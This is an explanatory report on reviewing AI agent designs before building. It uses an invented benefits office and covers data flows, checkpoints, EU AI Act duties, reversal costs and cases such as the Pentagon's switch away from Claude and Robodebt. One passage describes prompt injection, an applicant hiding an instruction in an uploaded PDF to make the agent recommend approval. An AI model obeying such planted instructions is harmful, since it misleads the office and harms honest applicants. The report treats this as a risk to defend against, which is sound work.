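# Design reviews of AI systems before they are built: build or buy, autonomy, human checkpoints, data exposure and misuse

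## What does a design review of an AI system decide before anything is built?

A design review of an AI system is a governance review of its planned architecture: the components, the connections between them, and the points at which people step in. An organisation holds the review before it writes code or signs a contract, and the reviewers can approve, change or stop the plan. Engineers have reviewed software designs in this way for decades. Reviewers have more to consider with AI agents, which are programs in which an AI model chooses and takes actions over several steps, because an agent can send a letter or move money where an earlier system would only have displayed text. The decisions made in the review also tend to be the hardest to undo once people depend on the system.

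In an invented example, a benefits office receives 1,000 applications a day, or 250,000 over a 250-day year. Applicants attach medical records and bank statements. The office wants an agent that reads these papers, asks applicants for anything missing, recommends a decision and possibly issues payments. Ten caseworkers each have six hours a day for review, a total of 60 hours, or 3.6 minutes per application if they look at every one.

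### The decisions

Reviewers must settle six questions: whether the job needs AI at all, who builds and runs the model, what data goes where, how much the system may do and how much of that it may do unsupervised, where a person must decide, and how well the design resists misuse.

A design review should ask separately whether each part of the job needs AI. A web form can reject an application that has no bank statement attached. Once somebody has established an applicant's income, a short piece of ordinary code can calculate the entitlement and will give the same answer every time. A language model is good at reading free text such as a doctor's letter, which conventional software handles badly, so the case for AI in the benefits office rests mostly on that reading.

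If some part does need a model, the review decides who will build and run it. The office could buy a finished product, rent access to a vendor's model and build around it, or download an open-weight model (one whose parameters are available to anyone) and run it on its own machines. This choice largely determines where the data goes. With a vendor's model, medical records may leave the office every time the agent reads a file.

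An agent's autonomy is easy to confuse with its agency. Autonomy is how far the designers let the system act without a person involved. Agency is what the system can reach and change, which depends on its tools, permissions and data. An agent that plans its own search through the case files but can't change anything has a good deal of autonomy and little agency. An agent that follows a fixed script ending in a bank transfer has little autonomy, but its mistakes cost money.

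A checkpoint is a step at which the system always stops for a person. The office will probably want one before any refusal or payment, but a caseworker who must read a medical file in 3.6 minutes may end up approving whatever the agent recommends. An applicant might misuse the system by hiding a line of text in an uploaded PDF that tells the model to recommend approval. Security specialists call this prompt injection. The model reads instructions in somebody else's content and follows them as if its user had given them. Staff can misuse the system too, for instance by asking the agent about a neighbour's illness.

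These questions go to one review instead of six specialists mainly because each answer affects the others. Once the agent can make payments, a successful injection costs money, so caseworkers have to check payments carefully before they go out, which takes time. If the office removes medical details from the files to protect them from the vendor, the agent may no longer be able to assess a disability claim. A privacy officer and a finance director could each approve their own part of that design and still leave the office with an agent that does not work.

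### The parts on the diagram

Reviewers usually work from a diagram of the system. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists what the diagram should show. The central component is the model, which interprets inputs and works out the steps of a task. Its instructions are natural-language text that sets out the agent's role and limits. It may also have memory, which is information stored from earlier sessions or outside sources. Tools are functions the model can call to read or change something outside itself, such as querying the case database or issuing a payment order. Protocols are the standard formats in which agents exchange data with tools and each other. Designers add controls around these components, including access controls, automatic filters called guardrails, and requirements for human approval.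 Logging records what the agent did.

For the benefits office, a reviewer would want to know whether the model runs inside or outside the office's boundary, because each arrow that crosses the boundary on the design diagram carries applicants' data. The reviewer would also ask whether the agent keeps notes between cases, since details from one applicant's file could then surface in another's. Finally, the reviewer checks which tools can only read data and which can write it, because a tool that fetches a bank statement may look identical on the diagram to one that changes the bank account on file.

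Reviewers should pay particular attention to whether a limit is set by instructions or by access controls. A model will usually comply with an instruction such as "never issue a payment above 500 euros", but a payment system set to reject larger orders from the agent enforces the limit whatever the model does. IMDA advises organisations to prefer access controls, and to add monitoring or human review wherever they have to rely on instructions. If an important limit appears only in the instructions, the design needs to change.

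A simple diagram can make an agent look more limited than it is. Some agents have only one tool, a computer with a browser, but can use it to do anything a person could do by clicking and typing. The office could instead split its agent into three, one to read documents, one to write to applicants and one to prepare payments, and give each only the permissions it needs. But the three agents would then have to pass information to each other, and IMDA warns that sensitive data may end up in logs or with a less secure agent along the way.

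### How the review differs from other checks

Most organisations with an AI governance process have several checks, and people often confuse them. They differ chiefly in what they can still change.

| Check | When it happens | What it settles | What it can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake form | A team first proposes a use | Which further checks the proposal needs | The whole idea, though the form rarely holds enough detail to improve it |
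| Impact assessment | The team has a purpose in mind | Who could suffer harm, how badly, and whether the use is acceptable | The purpose, the people in scope and the safeguards to demand |
| Design review | Before code or contract | Components, data flows, permissions and checkpoints | The architecture itself |
| Pre-launch test | After building, before release | Whether the system behaves as its designers intended | Instructions, settings and the launch date; anything structural means rebuilding |
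| Monitoring | During use | Whether the system still behaves acceptably | Limits, permissions and whether it stays switched on, but not harm already done |

In practice, the two checks overlap. An impact assessor cannot judge how badly an agent might hurt an applicant without knowing whether the architecture lets it pay, refuse or only recommend. The architects need to know which harms matter before they can decide where to put a checkpoint, so they and the assessor probably have to go back and forth at least once.

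The pharmaceutical company MSD, for example, sorts its agents into five levels according to their permissions, their data and the human oversight they have, according to a case study in IMDA's framework. Agents at the lower levels get a lightweight review. Those in the middle go through an impact assessment, and those higher up go on to an architecture review and, where appropriate, testing. The company, which has 75,000 employees, therefore doesn't have to hold a full review for every agent. This depends on assigning the right level at the start, so the intake form has to cover permissions and data as well as purpose. The case study gives no figures on how well the process has worked.

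### Two older practices behind it

The method draws heavily on software architecture evaluation. In 2000 Rick Kazman, Mark Klein and Paul Clements of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University described the Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method, or ATAM. The evaluators bring together the people with a stake in a planned system and ask them for concrete scenarios, such as a server failing in the busiest hour. The group ranks the scenarios, and the evaluators work through how the proposed architecture would handle the important ones. They then list the risks and the "tradeoff points", which are decisions that affect several qualities of the system at once. The benefits office's payment checkpoint is a tradeoff point because a stricter check prevents more wrongful payments but makes people wait longer for money they may need that week.

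Security threat modelling is the other source. In 1999 Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg at Microsoft sorted threats to software into six categories, from impersonating a user to gaining privileges one should not have. Practitioners commonly draw the flow of data through a system, mark the boundaries where trust changes, and ask what an attacker could do at each crossing. IMDA recommends the technique for agents as a supplement to risk assessment. The threat model supplies specific sequences of attack, which the risk assessment then weighs. IMDA also points to taint tracing, in which the analyst follows untrusted data through every workflow it could enter. In the benefits office, the tracing would start at the upload button, because every document uploaded there comes from somebody with an interest in the outcome.

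Both practices need some adjustment for AI. Architecture evaluators could normally assume that a working component would do what its specification described. Nobody can fully specify how a language model will respond to a quarter of a million sets of documents. A sensible reviewer therefore assumes that the model will sometimes be wrong or manipulated, and spends most of the review on the system around it.

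### What official documents ask for at the design stage

The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard*, from 2025, is one of the more detailed official texts and covers much of what a design review decides. It has 42 statements of what a government agency needs to do, from design to retirement of a system, each with criteria that are either required or recommended. Agencies must define the problem and then compare AI with non-AI alternatives, starting from the simplest design. They must evaluate existing reference architectures, which are blueprints for systems of a given type, and consider as they do so whether to build in-house or use off-the-shelf products. They must also define how people will oversee and control the system, analyse possible harms, and build in ways to prevent, detect and interrupt those harms.

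Some criteria are requirements ("must") and others are recommendations ("should"). Choosing an operating model, which includes deciding where to host the system, is only a recommendation. The explanatory notes under each criterion are generally not binding either. An agency must therefore define its oversight mechanisms, but the useful advice in the notes, such as working out when a supervising human might stop paying attention, is only guidance. The requirement to identify where data will sit at each stage belongs to the data phase, after design, and a reviewer would do well to bring it forward. None of the seventeen design criteria is mainly about deliberate misuse. Adversarial testing, in which testers try to break the system's protections, is a recommendation for the later evaluation phase.

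An agency that buys an AI system still has to do design work. The Digital Transformation Agency compared its standard with a selection of government use cases and found that the design statements applied in full whether an agency built the system itself, adapted an existing model or bought a largely finished product. The only exceptions were incidental uses, such as a grammar checker inside a word processor. The comparison showed which statements could apply to each kind of project, but it did not test whether following them leads to better systems.

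In June 2026 the Digital Transformation Agency extended its earlier standard with the *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government*. The addendum is best-practice guidance, and the agency expects anyone working on agents to apply it together with the earlier standard. It has eight new statements, which cover governance, memory, design, data flows, the choice of agents and models, evaluation, tools and monitoring, and it adds to an existing statement on shutdown. At the design stage, it requires agencies to break the work into tasks, order them, give each agent its own identity and restricted access, and plan fail-safes, including minimum technical requirements for kill switches.

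The addendum lists choosing the tools and defining the decision points only as things agencies "should" do. Yet the Digital Transformation Agency justifies the design statement by the risk that a lack of clear decision points and approvals could let errors cascade. An organisation that uses the addendum as a checklist would be wise to make both items requirements. The agency also considers it suitable oversight to have a "human on the loop", where the system runs by itself while a person watches and can intervene. That might suit the benefits office when the agent asks for a missing bank statement, but it seems much too loose for refusing somebody's claim.

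Singapore's framework, now in version 1.5, is also guidance, and it addresses companies as well as public bodies. It has four parts: assess and bound the risks upfront, make humans meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and enable end users to act responsibly. The first part is the closest to a design review. It begins with a warning that some tasks suit a fixed, rule-based workflow better than an agent. IMDA then lists factors that make a failure more severe (how much error the field tolerates, access to sensitive data, access to external systems, the range of actions, and whether they can be reversed) and factors that make one more likely (autonomy, complexity of the task, exposure to external systems, dependence on an outside supplier, and complexity of the system as a whole). External systems appear on both lists because an agent that sends data out can leak it, and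 an agent that takes content in can follow instructions hidden in it.

The benefits office does badly on nearly all of these factors. It handles medical data, it reads documents from strangers, an error can leave a family without income, and a payment is hard to recover once the recipient has spent it. IMDA gives no scores or thresholds, so the office cannot determine from the factors whether to go ahead. They are more useful for deciding what to remove. Removing the payment tool would improve two of the worst answers, on the range of actions and on reversibility. IMDA leaves the organisation to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

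### "High-risk" in the EU AI Act, and when the duties begin

For an organisation in the European Union, some of this is law. The AI Act bans a few practices and places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) describes two ways a system can be high-risk. It can be a safety component of a product, such as a lift, toy or vehicle, that must already pass an outside safety assessment under the EU laws listed in the Act's Annex I. Or it can serve a purpose listed in Annex III, such as employment decisions or credit scoring. The European Commission's *AI Act* page also includes certain uses that control access to essential public services, and it mentions applying for a public benefit as a case where people may struggle to find out whether an AI system has treated them unfairly. Annex III names systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility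 for essential assistance benefits, so an EU benefits office planning this agent should expect it to be classed as high-risk.

A system with an Annex III purpose can still fall outside the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because, according to Skadden, it has no material influence on the outcome of a decision. The office would find this hard to argue for an agent that recommends approval or refusal, and easier for one that only checks whether an application is complete. Adding a caseworker at the end would not change the classification. According to a summary on Mondaq, a legal news site, the Commission's draft guidelines treat human involvement as irrelevant because it does not alter the system's purpose. Human oversight is one of the duties that high-risk status brings, along with risk management, documentation, logging and cybersecurity. Several of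 these duties affect the system's architecture, so the classification should be settled in the design review rather than in a legal check shortly before launch.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the EU AI Act in July 2026 and delayed its high-risk duties. They now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026), and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. Developers who follow the official standards are presumed to comply with the corresponding duties. But only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, when European Parliament Research last updated its timeline, *AI Act* (2025), so a team designing now has to work largely from the Act itself.

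If an organisation puts a high-risk system into service before the relevant date, the duties apply only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. (The European Parliament and Council limited this deadline to high-risk systems, although Orrick describes it as covering any type of AI system for public authorities.) An office that launched its agent in spring 2027 could therefore run it for about three years before the full duties applied, if it left the design largely unchanged. Adding the payment tool in 2028 might well count as a significant change and bring the duties forward. An office that launched in January 2028 would have to meet the duties from the first day.

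## Why are these decisions expensive to reverse?

A design decision is expensive to reverse once other things depend on it. Its reversal cost is everything it would take to undo the decision after the system is in use, plus any harm that can't be undone. Replacing the software is often the smaller part of that cost, because the organisation may also have signed a contract, sent out thousands of the system's decisions, let experienced staff go or handed over data that it can't get back.

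### What locks each decision in

Suppose the benefits office lets a language model calculate how much each applicant should receive, and realises after a year that it should have used ordinary code. Programmers could write that code in days, but the office would also have to check 250,000 past decisions. If it had stored the income figures that the model took from each file, the new code could recalculate every case in an afternoon. If it had kept only the final amounts, caseworkers would have to reopen the files. At 3.6 minutes per file, this would take all ten caseworkers 250 working days, with no time for other work. Storing the figures is a small decision at the design stage, but the office can't go back and make it after the cases have been processed.

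The choice of model gets harder to undo as developers adapt their prompts and tests to it. They reword prompts by trial and error until the model responds as intended, and they write tests for the mistakes it tends to make. A prompt that leads one model to request a missing bank statement might lead another to reject the application. After a switch, the team has to rerun all the tests, work out why some now fail, and look for new kinds of mistakes that the old tests may not cover. The contract may also require a notice period or a minimum spend.

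The office can stop sending medical records to a vendor by changing a setting, but it can't recall the ones it has already sent. At 1,000 applications a day, a flaw in the data flow that goes unnoticed for 20 working days exposes the records of 20,000 people, and fixing it protects only those who apply later. The harm depends partly on how long the vendor keeps the records.

How hard it is to reverse a decision about an agent's permissions depends largely on what the agent has done with them. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, distinguish changes that are easy to undo, such as a draft or a pending record, from those that are hard to undo, such as a payment or a final submission. They argue that reversibility depends on the action, not on who authorises it. A caseworker's approval may make a wrong payment less likely, but it doesn't make the money easier to recover.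 IMDA adds that a change is harder to reverse if it creates further obligations, as a sale or a contract does.

Other departments can also come to rely on a permission without telling anyone. The accounts team might retire its own payment forms, and a housing team might start using the agent's income assessments. Switching the agent off would then stop work in both teams, though neither took part in the review. Shutting an agent down properly also takes care. The Australian Government asks its agencies to close each agent's processes, deal with its data and memory, and remove or repurpose its tools and logs. A benefits office would want to keep the logs until the last appeal deadline had passed, because they may be the only evidence of why the agent recommended a refusal.

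A developer can remove a human checkpoint in minutes, but restoring it requires people who can judge a case, and by then the office may have moved its experienced caseworkers elsewhere. Those who stay lose practice if they mostly read the agent's summaries. IMDA expanded its advice on this loss of tradecraft in the latest version of its framework because the loss can affect whether an organisation can keep working without the agent.

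Protection against misuse is hard to add late because it depends on how the system's parts connect. If the agent does everything through one account with wide access, splitting that account requires new permissions and new tests for every connection. To find out whether anyone had already exploited the weakness, the office would also need the original documents and a record of what the agent did after reading each one. Without them, it can't easily tell an applicant who deserved approval from one who hid an instruction in a PDF.

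### Do late changes really cost more?

Software engineers have long believed that design decisions are expensive to reverse. The usual source is Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*, which drew on large systems at IBM, Bell Labs, the telephone company GTE and the defence contractor TRW in the 1970s. On Boehm's curve, the cost of fixing an error in a large project rises about a hundredfold before delivery. The curve is much flatter for small projects.

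*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) reviewed the literature and found that nearly every citation led to this book or to Boehm's related papers. The underlying data points are unpublished. One later table listed nine sources for the effect, but only Boehm's used real project data, and several of the others were made-up examples.

They then tested the claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. The developers had logged their working time in minutes and the stages at which each defect arose and was fixed. A typical requirements mistake took 13 minutes to fix during requirements review and 24 minutes during system testing, near the end of the project. A typical design mistake took 11 and 13 minutes. Nearly all the differences between stages were statistically insignificant, except that planning mistakes took three times as long to fix if they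 weren't fixed until developers tested individual units of code. Even among slow fixes, at the 90th percentile, the time for a requirements mistake rose only from 42 minutes to 126.

This is good evidence against a universal hundredfold penalty, but it has limited bearing on architecture. The median project lasted 61 days and had a team of six, and about a quarter of the fixes were simple changes to documentation. All the teams used the Team Software Process, which makes developers look for mistakes early, and two of the four researchers worked for the institute that developed it. Most importantly, the data stop before delivery, so they don't cover changes to systems that customers already relied on, such as replacing the payment process in a live benefits system.

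Menzies and colleagues accept that early mistakes in a baseline architecture may still be too expensive to change. Their example is an aircraft carrier, whose overall design needs a lot of work up front, while engineers can develop the radar displays within it more flexibly. Their closest figure for architectural change comes from Royce's study of a missile defence system with a million lines of code, where design changes, including changes to the architecture, took about twice as much effort as changes to the code and tests. Boehm credited the project's modest costs to a process that removed architectural risks early. If he was right, design changes may take more than twice the effort for a team that skips that work.

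An organisation should therefore keep the hundredfold figure out of its business case. For the engineering alone, a small multiple is easier to defend. Boehm's curve and the 171 projects both concern fixing software, so an organisation can't use them to estimate the cost of withdrawn decisions or lost staff, and actual reversals are a better guide to those costs.

### Replacing Claude at the Pentagon

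In February 2026 the US government suddenly had to change AI models for reasons largely unrelated to their performance. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products. The disputed contract was worth up to $200 million, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth allowed six months to switch to another provider, according to Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026).

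In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir, which hosted Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks, called it simple to swap one model for another. But engineers had to remove each integration separately, and any replacement had to pass strict security reviews. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office there takes months. Kahn also worried that staff who had learned by trial and error where Claude tends to go wrong might keep checking for its mistakes while the new model made different ones.

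The Pentagon took a little over seven months to stop using Claude after the order to do so. In mid-March its chief digital and AI officer expected to need more than a month just to begin the transition, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). On 10 September, Under Secretary Emil Michael estimated that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). The Pentagon had aimed to finish by the end of August, but stopped using Claude by early October. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) cites a BBC report that attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude.

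The switch was slower than planned but hardly a disaster. Stan (2026) reports in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* that Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said the change had no operational impact. Michael thought some military users much preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT. Both men have reasons to present the switch as a success, and a switch that doesn't disrupt operations can still take months of engineers' time. It also helped that Claude had little autonomy at the Pentagon. It summarised information and was not connected to weapons. An agent that updated official records or made payments would probably have taken longer to replace.

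The order affected suppliers too. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* cites an investor with ten companies that were replacing Claude in their defence work.

Anthropic has had mixed results in court. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She permanently blocked the label, the order to federal agencies and the ban on contractors, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

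A month later, an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case under a different law (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely. A win for Anthropic would not by itself put Claude back on the Pentagon's networks, since even Lin's ruling allows the Pentagon to buy elsewhere.

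Michael said the Pentagon's reliance on a single model was a mistake regardless of the dispute. Reviewers can at least ask how long the organisation would take to change models if it had to. The benefits office might keep a second model tested and ready, but it would then have to test every prompt change on both models.

### Robodebt and Commonwealth Bank

Reversals cost far more once a system has made decisions about people. The Australian government's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, was automated but did not use machine learning. It compared the income that welfare recipients had reported with their annual income in tax records. When the two didn't match, it often spread the annual figure evenly over the 26 fortnights of the year. But entitlement depended on what people earned in each fortnight. Somebody who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and claimed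 benefits, would appear to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight throughout. The government might then demand some of the benefits back. Officials had previously investigated such mismatches themselves, but under the new scheme recipients had to disprove the debt.

The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019. When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in June 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this and had to refund it. It also dropped the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million. Some of the harm could not be reversed. A royal commission heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after the government pursued them for debts.

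Lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be consistent with the law, but the government went ahead anyway. A design review would have needed the power to stop the plan, since finding the flaw was not enough.

Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, caught its mistake much sooner. In July 2025 it announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs, saying a new AI voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The Finance Sector Union took the matter to the national workplace tribunal. According to the union, calls were rising, and the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted the roles were not redundant and offered the staff their jobs back. If the bank had taken a year to notice, many of them would have found other work, and it would have had to recruit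 and train replacements.

### What coding agents have made cheaper

A critic of design reviews could argue that having to reverse a design decision matters less than it used to. AI coding agents can now write in hours code that once took a team weeks. It may be quicker to build a system, see what goes wrong and build a better one than to debate the design beforehand.

IMDA's framework includes a case that supports this view. Dayos, a Singapore company that sells AI agents for office work, used one to replace its own ServiceNow system, which handled requests to the IT department. Dayos retired the old system completely in 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licences. A company that can replace a system this quickly risks much less if it chooses the wrong software.

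But Dayos had an unusually easy case. It built the agent on its own platform for its own employees. About 60% of the requests were things like password resets, where a mistake does little damage and staff can reverse it. Dayos kept the agent away from the riskiest 10%, such as security changes. Before launch, it also assessed how bad an error would be for each type of request, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically check each step. This assessment covered a good part of a design review, and it evidently didn't prevent a quick replacement.

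The critic is probably right about internal tools whose mistakes are easy to correct. A team will often learn more about such a tool from a working prototype than from a long review. In the benefits office, cheap code would reduce only some of the cost of changing course.

| Decision | What coding agents make cheaper | What stays expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to use AI | Replacing a model with ordinary code | Correcting decisions that applicants have already received |
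| Who builds and runs the model | Adapting prompts, tests and connections to another model | Leaving the contract, repeating security approvals, retraining staff |
| What data goes where | Removing medical details from future files | Disclosed records, which nobody can recall |
| What the system may do | Removing a tool or limiting it | Recovering payments, and rebuilding manual routes that other teams have closed |
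| Where a person decides | Adding an approval screen | Finding and training people who can judge a case |
| Resistance to misuse | Splitting accounts and adding filters | Tracing past attacks without logs |

Being able to write code quickly may even make these decisions more expensive to reverse. An office that can connect its agent to another database in an afternoon will probably make more connections, and someone may have to undo them all later. IMDA warns of "agent sprawl", in which an organisation accumulates agents without central management and the older ones no longer work well with the newer ones.

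### When a review is worth its cost

A review costs money and delays the project, so it should prevent enough expensive changes to make up for that. On average, it pays when

p × r × (late cost − early cost) > cost of the review + cost of the delay

Here p is the chance that the design has a serious flaw, and r is the chance that the review finds the flaw and somebody acts on it. The late cost is the cost of the flaw after launch, and the early cost is the cost of fixing it before building.

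This example uses assumed figures for the benefits office. Its reviewers catch half of all serious flaws, so r is 0.5. A serious flaw costs €600,000 after launch and €60,000 before, and the review and the delay together cost €35,000. If one design in five has a serious flaw, the expected gain is 0.2 × 0.5 × €540,000 = €54,000, which is more than the review and delay cost, so the review is worth holding. If only one in twenty does, the gain falls to €13,500 and the office would be better off without the review. The break-even value of p is about 13%, but it changes considerably with the other assumptions.

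| Assumption | Lowest p at which the review pays |
|---|---|
| Figures as above | 13% |
| Late cost of €400,000, because rebuilding is cheaper | 21% |
| Late cost of €2 million, because applicants need compensation | 3.6% |
| Reviewers catch only one serious flaw in five | 32% |

The critic's argument is therefore a serious one. If coding agents cut the late cost by €200,000, the review would cost slightly more than it saved, even if one design in five had a serious flaw. But where a flaw could harm many applicants, the review is worth holding even if serious flaws are rare.

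An organisation can roughly estimate p by counting how many of its past systems needed a structural change after launch. Estimating r is harder. In the Robodebt case, r was effectively zero because officials had the legal advice and did not follow it.

The late cost is easy to set too low because the office's accounts don't include losses to other people, such as an applicant who goes without income for a month. The formula also uses averages, which can hide a small chance of ruin. If a flaw would usually cost €100,000 but might occasionally cost €10 million, the office should ask whether it could survive the €10 million loss.

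Delay has drawbacks too. At Dayos, a six-week wait would have added about $14,000 in licence fees. In the benefits office, delay would also hurt applicants if the agent would have got money to them sooner.

The office can also narrow the review. Suppose it examined only the payment permissions and the data sent outside the office, at a cost of €10,000, including the delay. If one design in twenty had a serious flaw in those areas, and the reviewers still caught half of them, the expected gain of €13,500 would justify the review.

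## Should the organisation build the system, buy it or adapt one?

Most organisations that adopt an AI system combine bought components with their own work. New York City spent over $600,000 on a chatbot that answered legal questions, then shut it down because its advice was unreliable. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the chatbot as internally developed, but it ran on Microsoft's Azure AI service, so the city had built only part of it. A design review should therefore establish who will control each part of the system, because that determines what the organisation can fix when something goes wrong.

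### Six ways to get a system

The benefits office has roughly six options. It could buy a finished product for processing claims. It could write its own software that calls a vendor's model over the internet, usually paying by the token (a piece of text averaging about three quarters of an English word). The software could instead use an open-weight model, either hosted by a cloud company or run on the office's own machines. The office could also fine-tune an open-weight model, which means training it further on examples such as past claims. Or it could train a model from scratch.

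| Option | Who controls updates | Logs | Tests | Safeguards | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished product | Vendor | Vendor, which may let the office export them | Vendor; the office can try the product on its own cases | Vendor, apart from a few settings | Office can stop using it; vendor can withdraw it |
| Vendor's model in the office's software | Vendor for the model, office for the rest | Office for what it sends and receives | Vendor for the model, office for the whole system | Both | Office or vendor |
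| Hosted open-weight model | Office picks the version while the host offers it | Office for what it sends and receives | Office | Office, plus any filters the host adds | Office or host, but the office can move the model elsewhere |
| Self-run open-weight model | Office | Office | Office | Office, on top of the model's own training | Office |
| Fine-tuned model, self-run | Office, which must repeat the tuning for each new base model | Office | Office, including a check for anything the tuning broke | Office; tuning can weaken the model's own safeguards | Office |
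| Model trained from scratch | Office | Office | Office | Office, from the training data onwards | Office |

A hosted open-weight model gives the office a good deal of control. If the host raises its price, the office can run the same model on another host and keep its prompts and most of its tests. It should rerun the tests, since hosts may compress a model or use different settings. Some vendors of closed models offer a dedicated copy that doesn't change unexpectedly and runs in a cloud environment the customer has approved. Lu and colleagues expect a dedicated copy to be cheaper than paying per request only if the customer uses it heavily.

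Retrieval is usually a better way than fine-tuning to give a model an organisation's rules. The software finds the relevant passages in the organisation's rulebook and adds them to the prompt, so when benefit rates change in January, staff can replace a document instead of retraining the model. Fine-tuning makes more sense when the model lacks a skill, such as reading a language that was rare in its training data.

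Singapore's government-funded SEA-LION project needed models for languages such as Khmer and Lao. The team trained its first models, released in 2023, from scratch, partly because Meta's LLaMA-1 licence ruled out commercial use. Once models with more permissive licences appeared, the team adapted those instead. It later cut its largest model from 70 billion parameters to 27 billion because users in the region found large models too expensive to run.

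Training a model from scratch is an option for governments and large companies, but an office with ten caseworkers can rule it out. The final training run of DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open-weight model, cost about $5.6 million. Lu and colleagues cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as the final run, which would put the total at $7 million to $22 million before salaries.

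### Who is legally responsible?

The EU AI Act distinguishes between the provider of a system, which develops it or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. For a high-risk system, the provider has most of the duties, and Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) lists the main ones. The provider must manage risks and write technical documentation throughout development. Before launch, it must assess whether the system complies, declare that it does, attach the CE mark and register the system in an EU database.

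If the office buys a product that its vendor has assessed for deciding benefit claims, the office is normally only a deployer, but it still has substantial duties, which the European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out. It must follow the vendor's instructions, have competent people oversee the system, tell applicants that it is using AI, and keep any logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use, so it needs another way to process claims. As a public authority, it can't use a high-risk system that isn't registered in the EU database.

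If the office built the agent itself around a vendor's general-purpose model, it would become a provider and be legally responsible for the whole system, even though it rents the model. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) describes a company that does this to rank job applicants and takes on the provider's duties because it has given the model a high-risk purpose. (CERRE is a Brussels think tank whose members Apple and Microsoft were among those that supported or contributed to the series.) The office would also become a provider if it built the agent around an open-weight model that it ran itself.

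According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a buyer becomes a provider if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, substantially modifies such a system, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. An organisation can easily do the last of these by accident.

Suppose the office gives caseworkers a general-purpose chatbot for writing emails. A caseworker might paste in a claim and ask whether the applicant qualifies. In the European Commission's *Essential Services* examples, a chatbot intended to answer a caseworker's legal questions about a particular claim is high-risk. A tool that only summarises medical reports is exempt from the high-risk duties, as long as the caseworker must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. The office's chatbot could do either job. CERRE thinks the law is unclear on occasional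 uses like this, and on agents that start doing high-risk work that nobody assigned them. Data Protection Report advises organisations to back up their policies with technical controls. The office could, for example, block the chatbot from opening case files.

A provider that relies on the exemption has to document why it applies and register the system, though Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* notes that the July 2026 amendments allow a simpler procedure. The exemption is never available for a system that profiles people.

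Substantial modifications are harder to identify. In another of CERRE's examples, a retailer buys a tool for ranking job applicants, then uses it to assess existing staff for promotion and adds video analysis, which probably counts as a substantial modification. It is less clear whether lowering the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's own settings counts. If the vendor replaces the underlying model, the answer depends partly on whether the original compliance assessment anticipated the change. An office that is the provider should therefore describe in that assessment how it will replace and retest models, since it will almost certainly have to do both.

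The July 2026 amendments also specify that the original provider must give a buyer that has become a provider sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow targeted access for testing. The original provider has none of these duties if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The office should check for such a term before it chooses a vendor, because the term could leave it to prove compliance with little help.

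A provider of a high-risk system also needs a written agreement with each supplier, covering the information and technical access the provider requires. Free open-source components are exempt, except for general-purpose models. The office therefore formally needs an agreement even with the developer of a general-purpose model it has downloaded, and it may struggle to get one.

### Fine-tuning and the one-third rule

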